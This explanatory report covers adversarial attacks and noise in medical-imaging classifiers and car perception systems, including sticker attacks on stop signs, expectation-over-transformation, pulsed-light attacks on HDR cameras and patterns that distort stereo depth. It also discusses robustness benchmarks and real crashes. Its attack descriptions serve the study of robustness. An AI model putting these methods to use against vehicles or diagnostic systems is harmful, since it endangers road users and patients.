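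Reporting both is sensible, but these numbers are weak evidence about medical models. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, with no training on medical images. A network that has never learned the nine classes of PathMNIST, one of the four collections, would get about eight in nine images wrong without any attack. The researchers counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report accuracy on clean images. Many of these successes may be images that the networks got wrong before the attack, which would also explain why a larger budget made so little difference. The budget matters a great deal in tests that count only images the network first got right.

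### Smaller changes that are easier to detect

Several researchers have claimed that medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known work on this, by Ma and colleagues, who used four standard attacks on diagnostic networks and found that the attacks needed smaller perturbations than on ordinary photographs. They also found that the altered images were easy to detect, which they attributed to noise that the attacks spread outside the diseased area.

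*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes several features of medical images that could help an attacker. The training sets are small and unbalanced, which makes overfitting more likely. The same anatomy also appears in the same place in every patient, so an attacker knows roughly where a change will affect the classification. This uniformity may also help the defender. If every chest X-ray has smooth dark regions in the same places, noise added there is unusual, and a detector can learn to spot it.

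The amount of added noise needed to fool a classifier also depends on the size of the images and the number of classes, so a difference between medical images and ordinary photographs could have nothing to do with medicine.

Noise outside the lesion may give an attack away, so LatAtk alters only the lesion. One network outlines the lesion, and another creates a perturbation inside the outline that disturbs the features a classifier relies on. Li and colleagues tested it with four convolutional networks on 3,662 retinal photographs and about 10,000 photographs of skin growths.

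On the retinal photographs, the attack succeeded an average of 90.3% of the time with five grades of disease and 89.0% with two classes. On the skin photographs, it succeeded an average of 37.4% of the time in the two-class version, benign or malignant. These averages include attacks on networks other than the one used to create the perturbation.

The relevant figure for the dishonest dermatologist is 37.4%, because the insurer would want to know whether the mole is malignant. In the version with seven skin conditions, an attack also counts as a success if it turns one harmless growth into another, even though the dermatologist couldn't bill for that change. Success rates from tasks with many classes can therefore make fraud look easier than it is.

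It is uncertain how well LatAtk hides its changes to an image. Li and colleagues give the largest allowed change as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 3 and 26 brightness steps, and 26 is not far below the level that Curl and colleagues call clearly visible. Li and colleagues also measured concealment by how similar the altered image was to the original. A detector doesn't have the original, so a high similarity score doesn't mean that the altered image would escape detection.

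Other attacks use a generative network to redraw parts of the image, which may also change what a doctor sees. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested only one computer-aided diagnosis model on such images, with a tenth of the data as its test set, and did not establish how the images affect radiologists' own diagnoses. This gap matters because doctors can catch the errors that ordinary perturbations cause in a model, but not if the same change misleads them too.

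### An attack used as a quality test

Researchers also use attacks to look for weak points when fraud is not a concern. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* examines a network that helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT scans. The network is given scans of a plastic block containing cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide. It marks where a cylinder is and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 3, how certain a person would be of seeing it. Hospitals can use these predictions to look for the lowest dose at which people could still see small objects.

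A one-step attack changed the predicted score in up to 75% of the scans without visibly changing the picture. With moderate limits on the added noise, it disrupted the predicted location in up to 42%. Some of the score changes may be minor, since a shift from "probably there" to "certainly there" counts as a successful attack.

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in only 52% of cases on the same score. It should do at least as well as a single-step attack because it has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the lower figure suggests that the search got stuck. The network produces one continuous score, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores for the attack to work. This conversion may have spoiled the gradient.

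After adversarial training, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on the score fell to 7%. The one-step attack still succeeded about 60% of the time with a budget of 0.1, so the 7% probably makes the retrained network look safer than it is. Although nobody has an obvious reason to attack this network, an accidental error of the same kind could matter more than a single wrong diagnosis, because the hospital would apply the resulting dose to many patients.

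### Which access makes the risk realistic

An attacker must be able to change the image, know enough about the model, and have no easier way to get the same result. The people in the examples differ most in whether they have an easier way.

| Who alters the image | Who runs the model | What they probably know about it | An easier way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic that bills an insurer | The insurer | Its general design, and which claims it approved | Submit the most favourable of several photographs |
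| A drug company in a trial | A regulator or independent laboratory | Possibly everything, if the regulator prescribes a standard model | None that would survive a second analysis of the same scans |
| A developer that tests its own model | The developer | Everything | Invent the score, which a repeat of the test would expose |
| A health worker with a diagnostic phone | The phone | Everything, if someone can copy the model from the phone | Write down a false result |
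| An intruder in a hospital network | The hospital | Very little | Change the report |

The developer is an addition to the original examples. Li and colleagues cite Rosenblatt and colleagues, who argue that tiny changes to biomedical data can make a model seem much more accurate than it is. A company seeking approval for a weak model would have the model's weights, the test images and a strong financial motive. If it submitted altered images with the model, a regulator who repeated the test would get the same inflated score. The regulator can prevent this by testing the model on images the company has never had.

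A malaria model on a phone is exposed to the white-box attack that reduced Swin-Tiny to 0%, but full knowledge of the model makes no difference to the health worker, who can write down a false result without it. The drug company is more worrying because it could have the weights and months to prepare the images, and it may have no simpler method that would hold up as well.

The billing example is weaker than it first appears. The clinic has legitimate access to its own photographs, so it doesn't need to break into anything, but it would have to build a substitute for the insurer's model. The skin results suggest that around half of its attempts might work, and fewer if the two models' designs differ. The clinic could learn from the insurer's decisions, but each query would be a signed claim in a real patient's name. Retaking the photograph would probably be an easier way to commit the fraud.

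An attacker gains little from perturbing a scan in an ordinary hospital, where one organisation owns both the scanner and the model, and a radiologist also reads the scan. Accidental noise is the more pressing problem there. That would change if hospitals let models clear scans that no doctor sees, or if payments began to depend on the model's answer. A fingerprint made inside the scanner would then guard against later changes to the file, unless the person with the motive to cheat also controls the scanner.

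## Noise, weather and sensor faults in vehicle perception

A hospital can repeat a blurred scan, but a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second and has to act on whatever its sensors have just recorded. However, its software combines data from several cameras, and often other sensors, over many frames. Whether a misread frame causes harm depends on how the rest of the software uses it.

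### From sensor to brake

A typical system works in stages:

1. Cameras record images. Many cars also carry lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances.
2. A detector finds the objects. Many current detectors first convert the images into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the ground around the car, and place boxes on that map.
3. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames and estimates how fast each object is moving.
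4. A predictor estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds.
5. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller steers and brakes.

Most noise enters when the camera captures the image. In low light a camera collects few photons, so the picture is grainy. A longer exposure collects more, but a car at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres during a 0.01-second exposure, which blurs nearby objects. Glare turns pixels pure white and erases the detail there. Dirt on the lens covers the same part of every frame, and an overloaded computer or a loose cable can lose frames altogether.

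Fog affects both kinds of sensor. A pixel that shows an object at distance d has the brightness

J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the object's true brightness, A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. If visibility is about 100 metres, β is roughly 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, so its echo drops to about 5% of its strength in clear air. The droplets also reflect some of the light, which can put false points in front of the car.

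Lidar data are sparse even in good weather. If 32 beams are spread evenly over 40 degrees, neighbouring beams are 1.1 metres apart at 50 metres, so one or two hit a pedestrian. With half the beams, the lidar may miss the pedestrian. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) consider reductions from 32 beams to as few as one, a field of view cut from 360 to 90 degrees, and cars left with one working camera out of six.

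The later stages can make a small error worse. A tracker usually requires several detections before it treats an object as real, because a single detection may be a false alarm. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in the time it takes to collect three frames at ten frames a second. If noise makes the detections flicker, the tracker may drop the object and start again, losing its speed estimate.

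### Damaging clean recordings on purpose

Researchers usually measure these effects by adding artificial damage to recorded drives. Two standard collections are KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI contains mostly clear weather, as Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. In 2023, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues made corrupted versions of both, called KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. Their full list has 27 corruptions, each at five levels of severity:

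| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensors | 10 | Noise in the pixels or the lidar points, missing points, a narrower lidar view, interference from another lidar |
| Motion | 3 | Motion blur, errors in correcting for the car's own movement |
| Objects | 8 | Missing or noisy points on one object, objects with distorted shapes |
| Alignment | 2 | Camera and lidar out of step in space or in time |

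In the tests, the motion group reduced detector performance the most. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, and those that also had lidar held up better.

RoboBEV, a narrower benchmark from the same year, tests bird's-eye-view detectors on camera input degraded by fog, snow, motion blur, too much or too little light, fewer colour levels, dead cameras or lost frames, each at three levels of severity.

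As with ImageNet-C, a good score on these benchmarks means less if the detector has trained on similar corruptions. Song and colleagues report an average precision of 86.71% for cars in simulated fog and snow on KITTI, against 62.58% for an earlier detector, but they had first trained their image network to restore clean pictures from corrupted ones, using all the benchmark's corruption types. Ding and colleagues train only on clean data, which is a fairer test.

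### What corruption does to a bird's-eye-view detector

BEVFormer is a widely used detector that combines images from six cameras with information from earlier frames. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its score BEVFormer loses under ten kinds of damage and how much their repair method of the same name restores. They adapted RoboBEV's protocol, leaving out motion blur and colour reduction and adding Gaussian noise and three attacks.

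Their scores for object detection use the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which is not the same as mAP:

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of five accuracy scores) / 10

The detector gets a separate accuracy score for the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as "parked") of the objects it found. Each score is one minus the average error, or zero if that error is greater than one. A detector with an mAP of 40% and an average error of 0.4 on all five has an NDS of (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) / 10, or 50%. Neither mAP nor the NDS is the percentage of objects found.

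The table averages over three levels of severity. BEVDiffuser is a rival repair method, based on the denoising networks used in image generators.

| Condition | BEVFormer | With BEVDiffuser | With RESBev | In RESBev's training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.8 | 53.7 | 53.3 | Yes |
| Fog | 34.81 | 45.71 | 51.35 | Yes |
| Too bright | 40.31 | 44.84 | 51.98 | Yes |
| Lost frames | 35.79 | 44.69 | 51.81 | Yes |
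| FGSM | 30.10 | 44.31 | 50.21 | Yes |
| PGD | 28.18 | 40.87 | 50.19 | Yes |
| Noise | 29.97 | 45.14 | 50.87 | No |
| Too dark | 26.71 | 44.91 | 51.32 | No |
| Snow | 30.19 | 43.71 | 50.92 | No |
| Dead cameras | 29.84 | 44.87 | 51.15 | No |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 22.81 | 38.18 | 49.88 | No |

Random noise and PGD lower BEVFormer's score by similar amounts, but PGD does so with much smaller changes to the images. The noise has a standard deviation of 10% to 30% of the brightness range, or about 26 to 77 brightness steps, while PGD changes no value by more than four steps. The gap between random and worst-case noise is therefore as wide for this detector as it is for classifiers.

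A second detector, BEVFusion, uses lidar as well as cameras. Its score drops from 70.9 on clean data to an average of 51.08 on the unseen corruptions, even though Zhuo and colleagues describe these corruptions as altering only the camera images. Ding and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to designs that mix the two sensors' data so closely that damage to one interferes with the other. Even so, with the help of lidar, BEVFusion performs about as well on the corrupted data as BEVFormer does in clear conditions.

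In RESBev's own tests, the average score is 51.11 on the corruptions used in training and 50.83 on the others. These results may overstate how well RESBev handles new corruptions, because some of the "unseen" ones closely resemble those used in training. Darkness and excess brightness both multiply the pixel values by a constant, and Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the gradient, as PGD does.

How RESBev works matters more for safety. It takes the map from the previous frame, adjusts it for the car's movement and predicts what the current map should look like. It then adds information from the damaged current images that fits this prediction. To see how much each step contributes, Zhuo and colleagues attached RESBev to an older system, Lift-Splat-Shoot, and measured how well the vehicle areas on its map overlapped the real ones. Prediction alone, without the current images, scored 26.67%.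 Adding the images raised the score to only 29.02%.

Most of the recovered score therefore comes from memory of earlier frames. Memory helps detect a lorry that was already in view, but not a child who has just stepped out from behind it. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction can't anticipate a car that suddenly enters the scene, which is why they add the current images. Averaging over all vehicles mostly hides this problem, because most vehicles in one frame were also in the previous one.

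The results for dead cameras also suggest that the current images matter little, since losing most of the view barely lowers the score. Lift-Splat-Shoot with RESBev scores 28.39% with one of six cameras black and 28.31% with four black. The test program picks the dead cameras at random, and the paper doesn't state whether the choice stays the same throughout a sequence. If the choice changes with every frame, each camera soon works again, unlike a broken camera on a real car.

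RESBev also recovers less of the lost performance on the mapping task than on detection. With RESBev, SimpleBEV, another camera-based system, scores 55.91% on clean images and 33.83% in the lightest simulated fog.

SimpleBEV with RESBev improves from 30.84% to 32.42% as the PGD attack budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255. A sound attack should do at least as much damage with the larger budget, because it could reuse any perturbation from the smaller one. A likely explanation is that the perturbations target the original system and not the repaired one, though the paper does not specify which. As with any attack test, the 50.19 under PGD is only an upper bound on worst-case performance.

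### Simulated darkness and real darkness

Zhuo and colleagues simulate darkness by multiplying every brightness value by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3. Even at the darkest setting, multiplying by 3.3 would restore each value to within two steps of the original, so the image keeps nearly all its information. Yet BEVFormer loses about half its score. Dodge and Karam similarly found that networks failed on dog photographs that people could still recognize.

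Simulated darkness differs from a real photograph of a dark road. In the real photograph, the camera has collected too few photons, so brightening the picture also brightens the noise. Headlights and wet asphalt add glare in some places while others stay black. The simulation is therefore too easy in one respect, because it preserves information that the real photograph lacks. It may also be too hard in another, because a real camera adjusts its exposure before the detector receives the image. The simulation of lost frames is also unrealistic, because it replaces the missing picture with one from another camera. The detector may then receive the view ahead labelled as the view behind, whereas a real car would be more likely to have an old picture or none.

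Tests on real bad weather avoid these problems but create others. ACDC, a collection published in 2021 by Christos Sakaridis and colleagues, has 4,006 street images divided equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each is paired with a picture of the same place in normal conditions. Networks trained on clear daytime streets did worst at night. But the cars and pedestrians differ within each pair, so a lower score in the rain may partly reflect different traffic. Researchers also can't vary the density of real fog to find the point where a detector fails.

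In simulated tests, which condition does the most damage depends on the task and on how strong the designers made each effect. Among the accidental corruptions in the RESBev tests, darkness lowered BEVFormer's detection score the most. On the mapping task, noise did the most damage, reducing the score from 46.70% on clean images to 21.55%, while darkness was one of the mildest corruptions (28.06%). A simulated benchmark is useful for comparing two detectors under the same corruptions, but its scores don't measure how often a detector will fail on real roads in bad conditions.

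### From a missed frame to a late brake

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 20% of them. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres during one missed frame, and the tracker can usually fill in the missing detection. Ten misses in a row last a full second, in which the car travels 28 metres. If each frame is independent of the others, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

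A one-second delay in detecting a pedestrian can cause a collision. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If the detector should first find the pedestrian at 70 metres, a car that brakes immediately stops in time, but one that brakes a second later has 42 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h.

Independence is the weak point of the calculation. The causes of misses, such as fog, low sun or dirt on the lens, last much longer than a tenth of a second, so a frame that follows a miss is likely to be a miss as well. In each row of this table, the detector still misses 20% of all frames:

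| How the misses arise | Chance of ten in a row from a given frame |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 million |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | 1 in 2,600 |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss 90% of the time | 1 in 13 |
| 1% of encounters are in dense fog, where the detector misses 95% of frames; misses are independent otherwise | 1 in 170 |

In the last row, fog is rare and barely affects the detector's average. The detector still misses about 19% of frames in clear weather, but a long run of misses is almost 60,000 times as likely as the simple calculation predicts. An mAP or NDS value can't distinguish these cases, because it pools all the frames and ignores their order. A tester would have to report the lengths of runs of misses separately for each kind of weather.

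Slow processing makes even short runs of misses dangerous. In the RESBev tests, BEVFormer produced 2.7 maps a second, or 2.4 with the repair method attached, so a car at 100 km/h would move more than 10 metres between maps. Three misses in a row would last over a second. Even if misses are independent and occur in 20% of maps, the chance of missing in any three consecutive maps is one in 125.

### The Tempe crash

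On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At roughly 70 km/h, the car was then about 110 metres away and had plenty of room to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched her label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and after each change it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along a traffic lane. A person walking across a road moves about 0.7 metres every half second, so a few stored positions would have shown where she was going.

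The software identified the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away. A feature meant to prevent braking for false alarms then delayed the car's response for another second. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

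The sensors detected Herzberg in time, and the NTSB didn't attribute the changing labels to image noise, so the findings don't support the claim, sometimes made, that the crash was a failure of machine vision in the dark. The crash does show how badly an unstable label can disrupt later stages of a driving system. In a system built like this one, noise that repeatedly flipped a label could have had the same effect, even if the detector placed a box around the pedestrian in every frame.

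### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

The most direct official evidence on visibility comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls. Because of four reported crashes, it is investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. The investigation began on 17 October 2024 and covers about 2.41 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

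Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. To compensate, it added software to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras. This software allegedly fails to detect the problem and warn the driver. By March 2026, investigators had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that six additional crashes are under review.

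Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla says it can now avoid glare by counting photons directly, but in March NHTSA didn't know which cars had this feature.

These crashes are better evidence about real driving than any simulated benchmark, because they involved real glare and dust and the complete system. They support the concern about runs of misses, since a car that never detects the vehicle ahead has missed it in every frame. Nine crashes don't give a failure rate without the distance the cars drove in such conditions, and Tesla's incomplete labelling of its data may have hidden others. The evidence also doesn't separate the cameras' errors from the drivers' inattention, and NHTSA has raised concerns but hasn't concluded that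 the cars have a defect.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA (2026) says it will examine whether the system detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare, and the time from the first loss of visibility to the alert. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

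The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. This leaves out much ordinary bad weather, so a finding in this case may have little bearing on grainy night images or images blurred by rain.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still running, now with an estimated 3.2 million cars. The article followed a crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October, when a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that flares and flashing lights had affected the cameras,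 so the crash is not yet evidence about noise.

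## Deliberate attacks on vehicle cameras and lidar

An attacker usually can't edit the camera images in someone else's car, so they have to change something in front of the camera or on it, such as a road sign, the road surface, the lighting or the lens. The change must still work after printing, from many distances and angles, and in any light. The perturbation that made a classifier label a panda an "indri" would be lost in printing, because no printer can reproduce a sixtieth of a brightness step.

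### Why pixel-level perturbations fail outdoors

Distance alone removes most fine patterns. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide spans about 139 pixels at 10 metres but only 28 at 50 metres. Each pixel at 50 metres covers the area of about 25 pixels at 10 metres, so a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels blurs into grey. Viewing the sign from the side squeezes the pattern, and shadows change its contrast. The printer also gets some colours wrong, and the camera adds noise.

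Another problem with gradient methods such as PGD is that they normally change every pixel, including the sky and trees behind the sign, but an attacker can change only the sign. The background also changes as the car moves.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues showed that printed adversarial pictures could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone from roughly straight ahead. A year later, Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks rarely work under realistic changes of view, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

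### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the problem by including the changes of view in the search. An ordinary attack looks for a change that works on one picture. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the change that works best on average over many simulated views. It maximises

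E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, brightness change or added noise. P is the probability the classifier assigns to y*, the label chosen by the attacker. The distance d measures how different x and x′ look, λ is the weight of the penalty on that difference, and E is the average over the transformations. At each step, the program samples new transformations and follows the average gradient.

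Averaging removes patterns that depend on one exact view. If a pattern raises the target's score by 10 in one view and lowers it by 1 in nine others, its average gain is only 0.1. A pattern that raises the score by 1 in all ten views has an average gain of 1, so the search selects it.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a photograph classifier. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations, and the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a computed colour pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. The attack succeeded less often with a printed baseball, which received the target label "espresso" in 59 photographs.

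Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier from a wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation. The average change per pixel was about 100 times greater for the simulated 3D objects than for the flat photographs. Physical attacks are therefore often visible, and attackers try to make them look harmless.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made their perturbations to road signs look like graffiti. They combined simulated changes with real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, restricted the pattern to parts of the sign, and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce.

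"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested two sign classifiers trained for the study. One recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. To test this classifier in the laboratory, the researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in all 15 pictures, though sometimes by a small margin. In one picture, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

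For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, started recording about 76 metres from the sign and drove towards it at up to 32 km/h. They sampled every tenth frame, and the attack produced the chosen label in 84.8% of them. A similar pattern fooled the second classifier in 80% of the stationary pictures and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

These results show that a physical perturbation can fool a classifier over a range of views, but the tests did not involve driving software. The researchers had full access to both classifiers and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the first classifier gave the label they had chosen to 70% of the pictures on average, and the second to 60%. The classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively.

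A car's detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool YOLO, a widely used detector. This answered the objection about detectors, but it didn't show that the attack would fool a complete car, of which the detector is only one part.

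### Early tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. It describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab tested Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on a Model S. The researchers placed three small stickers on the road at an intersection. Autopilot treated them as a lane marking and steered the car towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this wasn't a realistic concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

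The Keen Lab result is stronger evidence of danger than the stop-sign tests because the whole vehicle responded. But the stickers worked by resembling a lane marking, so the result is weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations. Badly repainted lines might cause the same error.

### Published sign attacks on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) is the most thorough test of whether published sign attacks work on commercially sold cars. The researchers tested four 2023 or 2024 models from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

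The researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both, which made five combinations of car and sign. The researchers reproduced the published attacks RP2 (developed by Eykholt's group), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They had no access to the cars' own software, so they computed each attack on two public detectors. This gave 30 set-ups, and they ran each three times on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign.

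The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attack set-ups, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models. FTE failed on all four cars, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car. One was RP2, whose original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. A product can therefore be seriously vulnerable to an attack with a low average transfer rate. Wang and colleagues reported the vulnerability to the manufacturer, but owners can't tell whether they have that car.

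### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains many of the failures. To test for memory, they placed a sign in view of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Object tracking, by contrast, usually bridges a gap of no more than about three seconds.

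If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign is harder and faking one is easier. Suppose the car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each chance keeps it hidden throughout with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once, so even if it works just 20% of the time at each chance, it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

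Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks on public detectors, with full access to each detector:

| Attack | Average success over distances | Estimated success over a full approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers the signs it detects would almost certainly detect this one before passing it. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. An attack that works in 84.8% of frames would normally succeed against such a vote, but the remaining frames might be enough to defeat it if the car stores any stop sign it detects.

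The road tests don't fit the memory explanation very well. The only car without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks. The car that missed stop signs had memory, so its detector must have failed at every point of the approach. The other attacks may have failed simply because they didn't transfer to the cars' detectors. The recalculation also assumes that an attack's success at one distance is independent of its success at the others. A shared cause would make a long run of errors more likely, as with frames missed in fog.

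The tests had other limits. The cars travelled at only 8 km/h, so they took about 22 seconds to reach a sign 50 metres away. At 40 km/h they would have taken about 4.5 seconds and had fewer chances to detect it. Three runs also can't rule out occasional success, since an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues judged success by the sign display on the dashboard, so they didn't measure whether any car drove differently.

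### Pulsed light against merged exposures

Newer attacks interfere with how a camera or depth system forms its picture. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on high-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras. Many of these cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them into one picture. The software assumes that the light stays the same between exposures. A pulsing light can add more light to some exposures than to others, and the merged picture may then come out too dark even though the attacker has added light.

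The tests used seven cameras indoors, with the light 2 metres away. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured strength, as were a third of those from a Wyze security camera. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures. In a camera that wasn't using HDR, 27% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, so HDR's merging of exposures doesn't explain every effect.

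The vehicle test used a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the light 3 metres directly in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under the pulsed light, it displayed neither. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, but the areas around a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter.

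Domeke and colleagues say that this doesn't establish a failure of detection, planning or control. The light was off during the comparison runs in the car, so those runs don't show whether a steady light would also have removed the path from the display. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was small in daylight. A car at 30 km/h covers 3 metres in about a third of a second, so an attacker would find it hard to keep the light in the tested position in front of a moving car.

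### Stripes and camouflage that distort distance

A stereo system estimates distance with two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far apart the two positions are, which is called the disparity. The distance is

Z = f · B / disparity

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 20 centimetres, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. Now suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. The software may match one stripe with its neighbour and get a disparity of 25, which puts the object at 8 metres. A mismatch in the other direction gives 15 pixels and 13.3 metres.

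Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of it too close. The error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking, according to the University of Florida's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They used simulations and a real vehicle at a closed test site, but the announcement gives no distances or success rates and doesn't report that the vehicle braked.

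Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that ordinary repeated patterns, such as a striped fence, can cause the same error, so the finding is relevant to safety even if nobody uses it as an attack.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a vehicle with a fixed pattern whose appearance changes with the viewing angle. In its main example, the pattern shifts the vehicle's estimated position by 0.31, 0.63 and then 0.91 metres. The attack relies on the later stages of an approaching car's driving system. The predictor treats the growing error as movement into the car's path, and the car brakes hard. According to the paper, results may vary with other sensors and planning software.

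### Changes to the lens

Altering a camera lens affects one car wherever it goes, unlike altering a sign, which can affect every car that passes. *Adversarial camera stickers* uses a translucent sticker with small dots, which the lens blurs into faint patches across the whole picture. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses scratches, which turn incoming light into streaks, to cause errors in distance estimates from a single camera and in 3D object detection.

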